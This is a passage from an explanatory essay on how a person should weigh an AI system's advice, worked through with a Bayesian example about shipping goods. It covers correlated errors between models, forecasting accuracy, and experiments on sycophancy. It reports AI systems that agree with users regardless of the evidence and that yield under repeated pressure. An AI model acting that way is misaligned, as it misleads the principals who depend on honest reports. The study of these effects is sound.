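| 0 | 0.931 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.143 |
| 0.8 | 0.642 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.600 | It never disagrees |

When s is 1, the AI is as likely to agree about a bad batch as about a good one, so she learns nothing from its agreement. When s is above about 0.7, agreement cannot raise her probability to the shipping threshold of 2/3. Disagreement remains equally strong evidence, because this AI disagrees only when its test has failed.

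She can make these corrections only if she knows s. If the AI always agrees and she treats each agreement as a passed test, she will ship every batch and lose 0.2 on average. She and the AI will state the same probability, as Aumann's theorem would lead her to expect, but only because the AI agrees whatever the state of the goods.

Reports can also be unstable. *SWAY* (2026) describes a benchmark that found sycophancy in a range of models when a user kept pressuring them over several turns. It also cites evidence that a model's answers depend partly on how a prompt presents information. If an AI answers 0.9 to one wording of a question and 0.7 to another, it's unclear which figure a principal should treat as its posterior.

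### Errors that coincide

A principal who doubts one AI can ask another, but this helps only if the second doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Counting only these questions keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both are usually right. The rate is substantially higher for models that share a developer or a base architecture. It is also substantially higher for pairs of accurate models, so the errors that remain become more alike as models improve.

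Suppose a second AI repeats the first one's result half the time and otherwise runs an independent test that is 90% accurate. If both report a pass, the principal's probability that the batch is good should rise to about 0.959, or odds of about 23 to 1. A single pass would have raised it to 0.931. If she wrongly treated the two tests as independent, she would put it at 0.992, or about 121 to 1.

The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are nearly right, and better models may converge on those, which would be less worrying than a shared blind spot. Still, a firm that wants a second opinion should use an AI from another developer with a different base architecture, and even that may not be enough if both AIs are very accurate. The problem also affects debates between copies of one model, such as those He and colleagues ran, because both copies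 are likely to miss the same things.

### Accuracy without a shared prior

A good enough record could justify delegation even if the principal knew nothing about the AI's prior. In the flight experiment, people acting as the assistant for 48 of the simulated users chose the right flight 47% of the time in the last round. The three small models got between 68% and 76% right after Bayesian training. People saw only a subset of the users, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is large enough to favour letting a trained model choose flights in this game. Before training, the same models got 37% or 38% right, and people would have been the better choice.

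The models that He and colleagues tested did badly at forecasting real events, using questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. Answering 50% to every question gives a mean squared error of 0.25. On their fitted trend for step-by-step reasoning, a model with no drift did slightly better than that, and a model with a drift score of 0.04 did worse. Drift may not have caused the worse forecasts, since a weak model could both drift more and forecast badly for other reasons. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so a firm should score the AI it intends to use on questions like the firm's own.

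People also have to give an accurate AI's advice the right weight, but experiments on sycophancy suggest that they give weight to agreement instead. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research in which people who had talked to an agreeable model held more extreme views, felt more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. It also reports that participants trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. *SWAY* cites work by Batista and Griffiths, among others, for the finding that such models make people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

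This is the opposite of the recommendation in the table above, because an AI's agreement deserves less weight the more readily it agrees. It may also strengthen people's belief that they reason better than others, which Cowen and Hanson blamed for most human disagreement.

Asking people how much they trust an AI won't show how much weight they give its advice. Yan and colleagues note that most research on trust in AI relies on questionnaires, although people may report distrust and still follow the AI's recommendations. The firm could learn more by recording how often its staff ship a batch on the AI's recommendation after their own test has failed.
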